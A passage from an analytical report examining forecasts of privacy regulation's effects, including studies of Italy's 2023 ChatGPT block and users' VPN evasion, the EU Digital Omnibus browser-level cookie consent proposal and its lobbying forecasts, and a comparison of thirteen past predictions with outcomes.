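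The order bound OpenAI and placed no duty on users. The Decoder reported in *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "of course defer" and stop offering ChatGPT in Italy immediately. Italians who reached ChatGPT through a VPN therefore got around OpenAI's block without disobeying the Garante.

In its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the Garante set out what OpenAI had to do by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain its use of personal data and show the explanation to users before they registered or when they returned. It had to let people object to the use of their data for training, and correct or delete false information about them. It had to turn away anyone who gave an age under 18. Real age verification and a public information campaign could come later. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, two days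 before the deadline, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023).

The Garante let OpenAI choose between consent and legitimate interests as its legal basis for training on users' data. Under legitimate interests, OpenAI could train on a user's data unless the user objected. The number of Italians who objected would have been useful to forecasters, but the Garante did not require OpenAI to publish it.

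The investigation continued, and in November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, almost entirely on a procedural point, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026).

### From a fall of half to no clear change

Kreitmeir and Raschky published the first estimate, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), while the block was still in force. They used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, which logs the time of every public action. They compared 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France, and reported that the Italian users' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days of the block.

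That figure covers only software releases, meaning finished versions that others can install, and only users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. On a typical day, 2.4% of these users published a release, and the estimated fall was 1.2 percentage points. About 960 of the Italians listed an organisation, so the estimated effect over two days is roughly 23 fewer cases of someone publishing a release. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 10% to about 90%. Three other measures of activity showed no clear change in this group, and none of the four showed a clear change among users without an organisation.

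Over the next three working days in the data, the estimated fall in releases was too small to distinguish from zero. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought programmers had lost time looking for ways around the block and then gone back to work. But a chance dip would have disappeared just as quickly, so the recovery alone is not evidence of evasion. Press coverage was less cautious, and Discover's *How Italy's Ban on ChatGPT Revealed That Coders Already Rely On It* reported the conclusion that programmers' productivity had come to depend on ChatGPT.

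The version that replaced this one, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covers 36,358 users and adds Spain to the comparison countries. The main outcome is whether a user produced anything on a given day, such as new code or the solution to a reported problem. The comparison is between four working days before the block and four after it:

| GitHub users | Usual chance of output in a day | Estimated change | Relative change |
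|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23.1% | +0.6 points | +2.7% |
| Less experienced (joined in 2017 or later) | 23.4% | +1.9 points | +8.3% |
| Experienced (joined earlier) | 22.9% | −0.8 points | −3.5% |

None of these changes is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. For all users, the margin of error runs from about −4% to +9%, which rules out a fall by half in this measure, although the new version doesn't report releases separately. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, but the effect then shrank. Project owners also accepted more of these users' proposed changes, the study's most statistically secure result. Experienced users, if anything, solved fewer reported problems.

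Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code whose faults they couldn't recognise, though they allow that it may just have distracted them. The gain may have faded because beginners regained access to ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky had previously found a fall that also faded, and evasion could explain the fading in both cases.

Easter is a more ordinary explanation. The block began just before the week before Easter, when many people in Spain are on holiday. To check this, the researchers ran the same calculation for the week before Easter 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The result was not statistically significant, which they found reassuring, but the estimate for less experienced users was +6.5%, not far below the +8.3% for 2023, and it came from a much smaller sample. Dropping Spain or either of the other countries made little difference to the 2023 results,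 so Spanish holidays alone probably don't explain them, though Italians may still work differently before Easter.

Output could also have fallen among the programmers who lost ChatGPT even if the average effect was near zero. Suppose 30% of Italian programmers used it for their code and half of those got around the block. Then 15% of all programmers lost access, and if their output fell by 20%, the average would fall by 3%, which is within the margin of error.

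### How many people got around it

To study evasion, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italian searches about VPNs with a synthetic control built from other EU countries. On 3 April, the first working day of the block, searches were 52 points higher in Italy than in the control. The gap narrowed over the next three days and averaged 21 points for the week. These are points on Google's index, which measures searches relative to their own peak rather than as a share of all searches.

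The decline in searches could mean that people had found a VPN and no longer needed to look for one, or that they had given up.

The other evidence comes from Tor, a free network that hides users' locations by passing their traffic through several computers. The number of Italians using Tor in the standard way hardly changed, but the number connecting through bridges, which are unlisted entry points, rose by about 10%. The researchers think people chose bridges because firewalls find them harder to identify. But a bridge only hides Tor use from the user's own network, such as an office's. It doesn't disguise the point where traffic leaves Tor for a website, so OpenAI would have had the same chance of recognising Tor traffic either way. The rise in bridge users may therefore have had little to do with ChatGPT.

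There were no daily figures for VPN use. The searches are fairly good evidence that many Italians looked for a way around the block, but nobody has published a count of those who succeeded.

OpenAI's visitor records could have been misleading too, because they would place VPN users in the wrong country. Suppose Italy and Switzerland each have 1,000 users, and after the block 300 of the Italians connect through Swiss servers while the other 700 stop using the service. In the records, Italian users fall from 1,000 to zero and Swiss users rise from 1,000 to 1,300. Difference-in-differences with Switzerland as the comparison gives −1,000 − 300, a loss of 1,300 users, when the actual loss is 700.

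### Analysts and share prices

In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied financial analysts, who forecast companies' earnings. Using tools that detect AI-written text, they found that analysts in Italy used AI less during the block. These analysts also issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same company. The comparison is good because news about the company reaches both groups, though different holidays could still affect it.

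An earlier version of the paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, reported that the gap between buying and selling prices for Italian shares widened, particularly for companies that few analysts covered. This gap often widens when traders are less sure what a share is worth. According to Mirova's summary of the paper, Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI also underperformed on the stock market by about 8.7% during the block.

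These results can be true even if programmers' output hardly changed. Many employers forbid VPNs on work devices, as Kreitmeir and Raschky point out, and a bank's analysts were presumably less free to install one than a programmer working at home. The work also differs. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong, while experiments had found that it helped people with ordinary writing.

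Share prices depend on what investors expect, so they can fall before any output is lost. If a firm is worth 15 times its yearly profit, even losing all of its profit for the month of the block would alone justify a fall of only about 0.6%. The estimated fall of 8.7% is equivalent to almost 16 months of profit. Either investors feared that the block would last or spread to other AI services, or the estimate includes the effect of something unrelated that hurt the same firms.

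The timing of any recovery could help distinguish these explanations. If investors had feared a long block, the affected shares should have begun to recover around 12 April, when the Garante announced the conditions for ChatGPT's return in a statement titled *ChatGPT* (2023). In either case, 8.7% would be a poor forecast of how much a similar block would reduce production.

### A first week and a year

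People adapt to a rule by changing what they do, so its effect changes even if the rule stays the same. If a block is easy to evade, the loss it causes can be very large for a few days and small afterwards.

In an invented example, everyone loses access to a service on the first day. Each working day after that, half of those who are still locked out and able to evade the block find a way to do so, and they then use the service as much as before. If $s$ is the share of users who never get around the block, the loss of use on working day $t$ is

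$$\text{loss}_t = s + \frac{1 - s}{2^{\,t-1}}$$

The table compares a country where everyone eventually gets around the block with one where 20% never do:

| Period | Loss if everyone can evade | Loss if 20% never do |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Day 2 | 50% | 60% |
| Day 3 | 25% | 40% |
| Day 5 | 6% | 25% |
| Average of first five days | 39% | 51% |
| Day 10 | 0.2% | 20% |
| Average of 250 working days | 0.8% | 21% |

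A forecaster who applied the first week's average to the whole year would predict a loss of 39% in the first country, which is almost 50 times too high, and 51% in the second, which is about two and a half times too high. The first-week averages are fairly close, but the second country loses about 26 times as much use over the year as the first. Nearly all of that difference comes from people who never get around the block, and they are hard to identify in the first few days because almost everyone is locked out.

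Users who went around the order are easy to see by the tenth day. Kreitmeir and Raschky's first study of programmers ends on 11 April and their second on 6 April, although the block lasted until 28 April. GitHub's public records cover the remaining weeks, so someone could still extend the analysis.

A forecaster also cannot assume that early effects will shrink, because the estimated loss of website visits roughly doubled in the months after the GDPR took effect.

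### Why the Italian case is unusual

The order came without warning, which helps researchers because nobody could prepare for it. But most privacy laws give people months or years of notice. Users who knew a block was coming could set up a VPN in advance and might avoid the large loss in the first days.

The block was also short and covered a single service. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that used OpenAI's technology, stayed available, so many programmers had a substitute. Someone who expected ChatGPT back within weeks had little reason to pay for a VPN or learn to use another tool. A permanent block would give people more reason to do either, but it would also give OpenAI and the authorities more time to stop them from getting around it.

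Programmers are probably better than most people at getting around a block, so the share who never manage it could be much larger among the general public. In the example above, that share determines almost all of the yearly loss.

Users can undo a rule this way only if it takes away something they want and can get back by themselves. Italians who wanted ChatGPT could get it back with a VPN. When Apple's software withholds data from advertisers, a VPN doesn't restore their access, and people who have refused tracking have no reason to help them.

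The estimates for programmers are also out of date. AI models are much better at writing code than they were in spring 2023, and programmers rely on them far more. A block today would probably reduce their output more while it lasted, and people would have a stronger reason to evade it.

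## Browser-level consent in Europe: forecasts still waiting for an outcome

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting people accept or refuse cookies once, in their browser. Browsers would have to let people give, refuse and withdraw consent, and to send their choice to every website as a machine-readable signal. Websites would have to obey the signal. Unlike California's browser signal, which can only communicate an objection, the European signal could also communicate consent.

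The requirement is Article 88b of the Digital Omnibus, a bill to amend the GDPR and several other laws. Article 88a would make sites put a "reject all" button on the first screen and wait six months after a refusal before asking again. A separate amendment to the EU's AI Act, also called the Digital Omnibus, is already law and does not concern cookies.

The bill needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments. Twelve governments asked for an assessment of the cookie rules' impact. A compromise text of 21 May 2026 extended the duty from browsers to operating systems, but the Council's June text no longer included the browser requirement. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the position governments agreed on 21 October deletes both articles. That position would let sites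 use cookies without consent for six purposes, including measuring advertisements matched only to the page they appear on. It would also shorten the time sites must wait before asking again after a refusal to four months.

Parliament had not adopted a position by late October, and negotiations can't begin until it does. Its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Article 88b could still return, and press publishers were asking lawmakers to delete it as late as 3 December. If it stays out, nobody will be able to test the forecasts about it, just as nobody could test QuBit's £10 billion forecast.

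### Who made the forecasts

The forecast of a €40–50 billion annual loss appears in *Europe's Cookie Rules Are Broken*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register. The paper predicts that consent rates could fall from about 70% to as low as 25%, and that European businesses would lose 30–35% of their advertising revenue.

The paper names no author. Meta is the most likely author, but the evidence is circumstantial. According to Lobbyregister's *Vereinfachung der Digitalgesetzgebung* (2026), Facebook Germany lobbies on this bill and updated its register entry on 30 June, the date in the paper's file number. The paper uses the return on Meta's advertisements as evidence, and two of its web links contain a code that Facebook adds to links clicked on its services. However, anyone who opened the links from Facebook could have copied the same code, and a paper by Google has the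 same filing date.

Google makes the same forecast in its paper. Both papers take the €40–50 billion from Implement Consulting Group's *Gone in one click* (2026), and both date the study to April 2025, almost a year before it was published. The shared mistake suggests that one paper copied from the other or that both used the same briefing, so they shouldn't count as two separate forecasts. Implement Consulting Group states that Google commissioned the study but does not endorse its estimates, though Google later used them.

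The press publishers predict a loss of up to 90% of advertising revenue, but the Commission expects the bill to save businesses money. A coalition led by noyb, an Austrian privacy group, supports browser signals. IAPP's *Can we solve the cookie banner problem in the EU* argues for Article 88b and calls the American signals a "success story". Browsers can already send such signals, but the American ones record only objections, so they can't be used to estimate how many Europeans would consent.

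### The missing word

The figures in the position paper seem inconsistent. The paper adds that businesses would lose another €600–800 million for every further 1% drop in consent. At that rate, a fall of 45 percentage points, from 70% to 25%, would cost only €27–36 billion.

The explanation is that the paper left out a word. Implement Consulting Group estimated the loss for each 1% *relative* reduction in consent. Going from 70% to 25% removes 45/70, or about 64%, of all consents:

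$$64.3 \times €600\text{–}800 \text{ million} \approx €39\text{–}51 \text{ billion}$$

This matches the headline and means that each percentage point of consent lost costs about €0.9–1.1 billion when consent starts at 70%. Google's paper leaves out the same word, so readers who calculate in percentage points will underestimate the forecast loss.

The position paper and the consultants also calculated the 45 points from different data. The position paper takes its 70% from Didomi, a company that sells consent software, and its 25% from the survey experiment on Apple's prompts. The consultants used Kraft and colleagues' figures for apps. After Apple introduced its tracking prompt, the share of traffic that apps could track fell by 34 points in Romania and 51 in Germany, with a weighted average of about 45 across seven EU countries. Because both calculations depend on Apple's prompts, their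 agreement supports the forecast less than it appears to.

### Sales that advertisers might lose

The predicted loss is larger than all the money advertisers spend on the ads in question. The consultants put EU spending on display advertising at €28 billion a year, so publishers could not lose €40 billion of it. The forecast is about advertisers' sales:

| Type of advertising | Spending now, € billion | Spending after | Sales now | Sales after |
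|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, on social media | 14 | 14 | 77 | 56–63 |
| Personalised, on other sites | 10 | 4 | 53 | 20 |
| Contextual (matched to the page) | 4 | 10 | 10 | 14–17 |
| Total | 28 | 28 | 140 | 90–100 |

The consultants assumed that total spending would stay the same. In their model, spending outside social media also stays at €14 billion, so publishers as a group lose no advertising income. Yet the position paper immediately follows the €40–50 billion figure with a warning that publishers "will be forced behind paywalls or shut down".

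More than half of the forecast loss in sales comes from outside social media, where Implement Consulting Group assumed that contextual advertising is 66% less efficient than personalised advertising. The first version of the study described the 66% as a fall in revenue for ad impressions that lose third-party cookies. That sounds like a fall in price, which is different from a fall in the sales advertisers get for each euro they spend. If a tracked advertisement costs €1 and produces €5.30 in sales, and an untracked one costs 34 cents and produces €1.80, the advertiser gets about €5.30 per euro from both. The lower price therefore doesn't show that untracked advertisements give a worse return, though they may well do so.

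The consultants also seem to have counted part of this loss twice. The spending they moved to contextual advertising had been producing about €34 billion in sales. Reducing that by 66% leaves almost €12 billion, but a chart in the first version appears to give only €7–9 billion. Subtracting a further loss for missing measurement would explain the lower figure, but the 66% already came from advertisements without cookies.

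For social media, they used two estimates from Meta's platform. One, from a randomised experiment with more than 70,000 advertisers, is a 31% rise in the cost of winning an extra customer. The other is a 73% rise, after Apple introduced its prompt, in the cost of each purchase *that Meta observed*. Meta may not see a purchase when the buyer refuses tracking. If €1,000 of advertising produces 100 purchases both before and after the prompt, but Meta sees only 58 of them afterwards, the observed cost per purchase rises by 72%, from €10 to about €17.24, even though no sales were lost. Treating the unseen purchases as lost sales would be similar to the mistake that readers of the ICO's figures made in 2011, when they took missing records for missing visitors.

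The consultants call the 73% figure "suggestive", but it determines the pessimistic end of their range. If they had used only the 31% figure, their estimated loss on social media would have been about €12 billion instead of up to €21 billion.

Even €12 billion in lost sales for advertisers would not all be a loss to Europe's economy, because competitors would gain some of those sales. For example, a runner who doesn't see one shop's advertisement may buy the same shoes from another shop. The consultants also excluded any changes in behaviour after the law.

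### Why Apple's prompt is a poor model

The 60–65% fall after Apple introduced its prompt reflects the effect of moving from opt-out to opt-in. European websites are already supposed to use opt-in, and Article 88b would change only where and how often people answer.

The consultants consider their forecast cautious because people had to refuse tracking in each app, whereas a browser would let them refuse everywhere at once. But it would also let them accept everywhere at once. Suppose every user now consents on 70% of sites. If they had to give one answer for all sites, they might all say yes, because that suits them most of the time, and consent would rise to 100%. They could also all say no, and it would fall to zero. If instead 70% of users always consent and the rest never do, it would stay at 70%. The present average is 70% in all these cases, so we can't use it to predict which will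 happen.

Google interprets the Apple evidence differently from the consultants it paid. It notes that only 25% accepted Apple's gentler prompt, and concludes that the "centralised nature of the prompt itself is the primary barrier". But people in that experiment decided about one company at a time, so it did not test a centralised choice. The consultants' argument depends on Apple's prompt being less centralised than a browser setting.

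Google also argues that people consent because they trust a particular site, so they will say no when asked about sites they haven't visited. This theory is reasonable, and there is some evidence to test it against.

### When people choose for the whole browser

In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) tested consent banners during ordinary browsing. They paid American adults to install a Chrome extension that displayed the researchers' own banners and, where possible, passed people's choices on to the websites. The 563 people in the final sample visited 20 assigned sites and then browsed as usual for a week. For each person and site, the extension randomly chose one of six banner designs.

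When the banner clearly offered all the options, people accepted all cookies on 65% of the assigned sites and 61% of the sites they chose themselves. On the sites they chose, they rejected all cookies 14% of the time and closed the banner without choosing 22% of the time. Hiding the "reject" button behind another click reduced rejections by 18 percentage points on assigned sites and 9 on chosen sites. When the researchers hid the "accept" button instead, no more than 19% accepted. Changing the colours or order moved acceptance by less than 4 points.

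The results give Google's theory only limited support. On the assigned sites, people were about 3 points more likely to accept if they had heard of the site, and another 7 points if they normally visited it. Removing both advantages would reduce consent by about 10 points, far less than 45 points. Differences between people were more than five times as large as differences between sites.

Google cites a survey for the French regulator in which 69% of people said they don't make the same privacy choices everywhere. In the experiment, 68.9% of participants varied their choices across sites, but only 30.8% did so across sites with the same neutral design. Much of the variation may therefore come from differences in banner design. The comparison exaggerates that effect, because each person saw the neutral design on only about seven sites and so had fewer chances to vary.

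Nobody in the experiment made a choice for the whole browser. Farronato and colleagues predicted it with a model that sorts people into three types:

| Type | Share of people | Best single choice in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptors, who strongly prefer accepting | 45% | Accept everywhere |
| Discerners, who lean towards accepting but are more willing to customise | 37% | Accept everywhere |
| Rejectors | 18% | Reject everywhere |

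If everyone made the best choice for their type, 82% would accept, compared with 25% in the lobbying papers. The researchers did not offer the 82% figure as a forecast, and it is probably too high. Their model assumes a neutral screen that nobody closes, and that everyone of the same type has the same average preference. Participants also had to let researchers record their browsing, which may have put off the most private people.

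The main result of the model is that browser-level choice saves time. People spent an average of 7.34 seconds on a neutral banner. At 53 sites a week and $36 an hour, that time is worth about $4 a week per person. The researchers estimate that replacing even the best banners with one browser choice would be worth $3.70 a week to the average user.

Supporters of Article 88b should be careful with this figure. Multiplying $4 by 52 weeks and 300 million people gives about $62 billion a year, which is larger than the industry's predicted loss and just as unreliable. This total assumes that every site asks again every week, although many remember an answer, and it values a few seconds of leisure at an hourly wage. The conclusion that one choice is better than many is better supported than the dollar value. In *Designing Consent*, a later version of the study, Lin (2026) calculates that banners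 would be as good as a single choice only if people valued their time as low as $3.10 an hour.

That version adds a survey of 471 people in the EU, along with two American groups. Across the three groups, 73% preferred a browser-level choice to their favourite banner, and Europeans answered much like Americans. But the survey was in English, so the European respondents were younger and better educated than average. People can also want a browser setting without intending to consent.

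A British experiment did ask people to choose for the whole browser. The government commissioned it from the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy, and Cross-Kovoor (2024), in *Browser-Level Cookie Controls Better Reflect User Preferences, finds Government-Backed Study*, reported these results:

| Design | Accepted all cookies |
|---|---|
| Banner on a website | 78% |
| Browser setting with all cookies already selected | 80% |
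| Browser setting with detailed information and separate choices | 53% |

With the detailed setting, 39% customised their choices and 8% declined everything. BIT's *Evaluating browser-based cookie setting options* also found that more people declined when the design presented declining as the recommended option. A pre-selected yes would be hard to reconcile with the GDPR, so the 53% acceptance rate is the better guide for Europe. Some of those who customised would presumably also allow advertising cookies. In the American experiment, only 7% of people who picked individual categories accepted the main advertising category. If the same share of the 39% did so, total consent for advertising would be about 56%.

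These experiments suggest that browser-level consent wouldn't necessarily fall to 25%, but they can't rule it out. The result will depend on consent screens that nobody has designed yet. Google makes Chrome, so it would design one of the most important ones. According to Cross-Kovoor, it was planning browser-level cookie controls in 2024. If it has tested designs on Chrome users, those results would be much more useful than Apple's.

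Both lobbying papers argue that one answer for all sites can't be specific and informed consent, as the GDPR requires. The argument is stronger against a yes to all sites than against a no, because a site without valid consent can't track people anyway. If courts accepted it only for a yes, sites would have to keep asking the people who had agreed. Fewer people would then consent than their browser settings suggested, and those who had said yes would save little time.

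### A range for publishers

A forecast for publishers needs at least two inputs: how far consent falls, and how much more an advertisement earns when the reader has consented. If consent goes from $c_0$ to $c_1$ and a consented advertisement earns a fraction $p$ more than one without consent, then

$$\text{change in revenue} = \frac{(c_1 - c_0) \times p}{1 + c_0 \times p}$$

The top of the fraction is the change in consent multiplied by the extra value of consent. Dividing by the bottom expresses the result as a share of current revenue. Suppose each advertisement earns €2 with consent and €1 without. If consent falls from 70% to 40%, revenue from 100 advertisements falls from €170 to €140, a drop of 17.6%.

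The low case below uses the 56% consent rate from the British and American experiments and the 51% premium that Kraft and colleagues found in American apps. The high case uses the lobbying papers' 25% consent rate and the consultants' 66% discount, meaning a consented advertisement earns almost three times as much as one without consent. The middle case uses a 40% consent rate, about halfway between the other two. Its 100% premium comes from Google, which cites a discount of 50–60% for advertisements without consent.

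| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent now | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Consent afterwards | 56% | 40% | 25% |
| Extra value of a consented advertisement | 51% | 100% | 194% |
| Change in revenue | −5% | −18% | −37% |
| Share of remaining spending that moves elsewhere | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| Change after that move | −5% | −26% | −53% |
| Loss on €14 billion of spending | €0.7 billion | €3.6 billion | €7.4 billion |

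The shares of spending that move elsewhere are guesses. Advertisers might switch to search engines or to social networks, which have a lot of data about their users without third-party cookies. Or they might keep their budgets where they are and compete for the remaining tracked readers, pushing up prices. If spending outside social media stayed at €14 billion, as the consultants assumed, publishers as a group would lose nothing, though some would gain at others' expense. Part of the €14 billion also goes to the companies that sell and place advertisements, so publishers' losses would be smaller in euros.

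It isn't even certain that revenue would fall. If 82% of people accepted, revenue in the middle case would rise by 7% before any shift in spending. The result also depends on the 70% starting point. A site with 40% consent today would lose nothing in the middle case, because its rate would not change.

### Could news publishers lose 90%?

The highest forecast comes from four organisations of press publishers. In EPC's *European press publishers warn Digital Omnibus consent rules could cut ad revenue* (2026), they warn that ad-funded news sites could lose up to 90% of their advertising revenue. The forecast covers all the bill's consent rules, including the compulsory "reject all" button and the six-month wait.

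A 90% loss of revenue would require much more than a fall in consent. If consent fell from 70% to zero, and advertisements without consent sold for 66% less, revenue would fall by 58%. For revenue to fall by 90%, a publisher would have to earn almost nothing from readers who refuse. Even if it earned nothing from them, consent would have to fall from 70% to 7%.

The publishers argue that without consent they would have trouble delivering advertisements at all, limiting how often a reader sees one, and detecting fraud. If that were true, refusals might cost more than the usual discount, and some publishers could be badly affected. But the Council's text would remove part of the problem by letting them limit repetition and measure contextual advertisements without consent.

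The Commission's draft also exempts media companies from the browser signal, to protect the funding of independent journalism. News sites could keep asking readers for consent themselves. Google argues that the exemption would be "effectively meaningless". In its example, a newspaper can show a reader an advertisement for running shoes only because another site recorded the reader's interest in running, and that other site would have to obey a refusal set in the browser.

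The objection is a good one, but "meaningless" goes too far. If a newspaper kept its 70% consent rate but advertisements shown to consenting readers lost half of their extra value, its revenue would fall by about 21% in the middle case, or 41% if they lost all of it. Both losses would be serious, but neither is close to 90%. The newspaper could also still use data from its own pages.

The publishers add that a six-month ban on asking again for consent would force them to track people who had refused tracking. A site does need to remember the refusal, but it can store "no" in the browser without a number that identifies the reader.

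### A British forecast that depends on uptake

Britain is considering a different way to reduce the cost of refusals. The government has asked which low-risk advertising activities could go ahead without consent. The ICO's *Advice on a viable approach to creating online advertising exception(s)* (2026), a cost-benefit analysis the regulator published in May, covers exemptions from the cookie rule much like those in the Council's text. It does not assess browser signals or the EU's bill. Under the exemptions, publishers could, for example, use some information on a reader's device for contextual advertising and measurement without consent, but would still need consent to build profiles.

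The ICO expects a "moderate net positive impact" but says this depends on how many publishers choose to use the exemptions. Large platforms that already have consent from nearly everyone would gain little. Subscription publishers and affiliate sites have more to gain because more of their visitors refuse consent. Small sites might benefit too, but their operators could lack the time or technical skill to change their systems.

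The total gain from the exemptions depends on how many sites use them. In the earlier example, with 70% consent, 100 advertisements earn €170, of which €30 comes from advertisements shown to people who refuse. If the exemptions made those advertisements worth 20% more, a site that used them would gain €6, or 3.5%. The gain across all sites would be about 0.35% if sites with a tenth of the traffic took part, and 2.8% if sites with 80% did.

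The ICO argues that firms would pay the costs only if they expected to profit. That argument is reasonable for firms, but readers who refuse consent would have no say in whether a site uses the exemption. The ICO relies on its safeguards to keep the risk to those readers low. It also has a stake in the result, because it promised the government a review of the consent rules as part of a package to support economic growth.

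Its forecast should still be easier to check than the €40–50 billion one. Researchers could count the sites that use the exemptions and measure how much each gains, which would show whether an error came from uptake or from the value of the advertisements. The British government must publish its own impact assessment before changing the law, and could improve on the ICO's by stating what uptake it expects.

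## What the cases share, and when an estimate carries over to a new law

The table compares 13 predictions with what happened. Two of them, about the ICO's website and the Italian block, began as readings of early data that other people treated as predictions.

| Forecast | Forecaster | Outcome measured | Result | Main source of error or success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British cookie rule costs £10 billion | QuBit, 2012 | None | Untested | Assumed strict enforcement |
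| Visitors leave when a site asks for consent | Trade press, 2011–12 | Recorded visits to the ICO's site | −90%; actual visits unknown | Mistook recorded for actual traffic |
| GDPR saves firms €2.3 billion a year | European Commission, 2012 | None | Untested | Guessed how many firms worked in several countries |
| GDPR cuts EU GDP by 0.8–1.3% | Bauer and colleagues, 2013 | None | Untested | Assumed a ban that the final law left out |
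| Websites lose almost half their traffic | Mirreh, 2018 | Visits to 6,387 sites | −5% over 3 months, −10% over 18 | Probably overrated targeted advertising as a source of visits |
| European users flat to slightly down | Facebook, 2018 | Daily users | −1.1% | Short horizon, own data and own screens |
| Apps can track 10–15% of users | App industry, 2020 | Trackable share of US advertising traffic | 17% | Apple fixed the question and enforced the answer |
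| California's law costs $55 billion at first | State's consultants, 2019 | None | Untested | Assumed that 75% of smaller firms were covered |
| 90% would always or sometimes opt out | Poll cited by EPIC, 2000 | Requests to large Californian firms | At most 0.1% of consumers a year for each right, at most firms | Ignored the effort of opting out |
| 60 million numbers on the do-not-call list | FTC, 2003 | Registrations in the first year | 62 million | One easy step, with state lists as a precedent |
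| The list costs 2 million jobs | Telemarketers' association, 2003 | Layoffs in news reports | About 4,600, an incomplete count | Converted phone numbers into jobs |
| Programmers' output halves without ChatGPT | Early study of Italy, 2023 | Chance of any output in a day | No clear change | Relied on a few events over two days |
| Browser-level consent costs €40–50 billion a year | Consultants paid by Google, 2026 | None yet | Untested | Borrowed its fall in consent from Apple's prompt |

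Only Facebook, the app industry and the FTC made forecasts that came close to later measurements. All three knew what choice people would face, and people who refused were still counted. But three successes are not many to generalise from, and the app industry's estimates ranged from 5% to 50%, so some were bound to be about right. Nobody can score five of the 13 forecasts, including all those of financial costs or savings.

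### Where the forecasts went wrong

QuBit estimated the cost of a strict reading of the cookie rule, and Bauer and colleagues estimated the cost of a ban that never became law. Such an estimate predicts what will happen only if the strict version is likely. A forecaster can state that probability and use it to calculate an expected cost. If there is a 10% chance of a strict regime costing £10 billion and a 90% chance of a lenient one costing £0.5 billion, the expected cost is £1.45 billion.

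There is some evidence that effects grow with enforcement. Johnson describes a British study in which Koutroumpis and colleagues compared industries by their share of the regulator's cases. After the GDPR, market entry fell by 12% and exit rose by 13% in the more scrutinised industries, relative to the others. The regulator didn't pick those industries at random, so they may have been changing anyway. The CNIL suggests measuring how far enforcement falls short in each sector, and thinks nobody has done this yet.

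People assumed that visitors missing from the ICO's records had stopped visiting. The same kind of mistake appeared 15 years later in a financial forecast, where the pessimistic end of the estimate for browser-level consent depends on treating purchases that Meta could no longer see as lost.

A consent rate depends on how the request is designed as well as on who sees it. The lobbying papers on browser-level consent took their 25% rate from one of Apple's prompts and applied it to a browser setting that nobody had designed. Treating the rate as a fixed preference can also make a forecast too low. In 2017 the advertising industry expected less consent than many publishers later reported, largely because the publishers asked in ways that encouraged people to agree.

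Forecasters also chose the wrong time horizon. The estimated loss of website visits was smaller in the first three months than in any later period. An estimate from the first week of a block that people can evade could be far too high for the full year. Effects change partly because people, websites and regulators adapt. Some Italians looked for VPNs, websites brought back the advertising vendors they had dropped, and the ICO relaxed its guidance the day before enforcement began.

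Several of the forecasts about money and jobs depended on counts that nobody had. The Commission guessed how many cross-border sellers had offices abroad, California's consultants guessed how many small firms the law covered, and the telemarketers estimated the number of employees from the number of phone numbers. More research on how people feel about privacy would not have supplied these counts.

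### Where the cases disagree

Early effects don't reliably predict later ones. The estimated loss of website visits roughly doubled in the months after the GDPR, while any effect of Italy's ChatGPT block on programmers seems to have faded within days. Perhaps Italians wanted ChatGPT back, whereas readers who had stopped visiting a website had no particular reason to return. But the Italian evidence is weak, and the block may not have affected programmers at all.

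Refusal rates are harder to reconcile. When apps showed Americans Apple's prompt, 64% refused, but when researchers showed Americans cookie banners that offered every option clearly, people accepted all cookies on more than 60% of sites. Refusing took little effort in both cases, so effort can't explain the gap. The word "track" in Apple's prompt might explain it, or the banner study's use of volunteers who had agreed to let researchers record their browsing. Showing Apple's wording to a random half of a website's visitors would help separate these explanations.

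Knowing who paid for a forecast helps less than one might expect in judging its accuracy. Telemarketers and app companies both stood to lose money, but the telemarketers' forecasts were far off and the app companies' were roughly right. Facebook's forecast also went against its interest in looking healthy. A plausible reason for the difference is that Facebook was addressing investors, who can sue a company that misleads them, while the telemarketers were opposing a rule, but a handful of cases can't establish this.

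A forecast's score can also depend on which study is used to judge it. Miller and colleagues found fewer visits to popular websites after the GDPR, while Zhao and colleagues found people visiting more websites than the comparison implied. Mirreh's forecast fails against either study, but a forecast of a 3% fall would look too optimistic against Miller's result and too pessimistic against Zhao's.

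### Three different tasks

James Heckman, an economist at the University of Chicago, argues that people often confuse separate questions about cause and effect. Heckman (2008), in *Econometric Causality*, distinguishes three tasks in judging policies:

| Task | Example | What it needs besides good data |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate a past policy | How many visits did websites lose because of the GDPR? | A believable comparison with a world without the law |
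| Forecast that policy in a new setting | How many would Brazilian websites lose under a similar law? | A reason to think that Brazilians respond alike, or a way to adjust for the differences |
| Forecast a policy never tried | How many Europeans would consent if their browser asked once for every site? | A theory of how people choose |

Heckman's idea of a setting includes the features of the policy as well as the people, so the GDPR's exact text under a stricter regulator would count as a new setting. There is no sharp line between an existing policy in a new setting and an untried policy. For example, California's opt-out signal already exists, but browsers will soon have to offer it to people who never looked for it.

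Most studies of privacy laws evaluate a past policy. Heckman thinks this kind of work has a great virtue, which is that researchers can avoid many hard problems by asking a narrow question. But without further assumptions, the answer doesn't extend to other policies. He also complains that researchers rarely separate the parts of a complicated policy. If one study measures the effect of a law with fines and a consent rule, and another measures the effect of a law with fines and a right to deletion, averaging the two results doesn't help much in predicting the effect of a law with fines alone.

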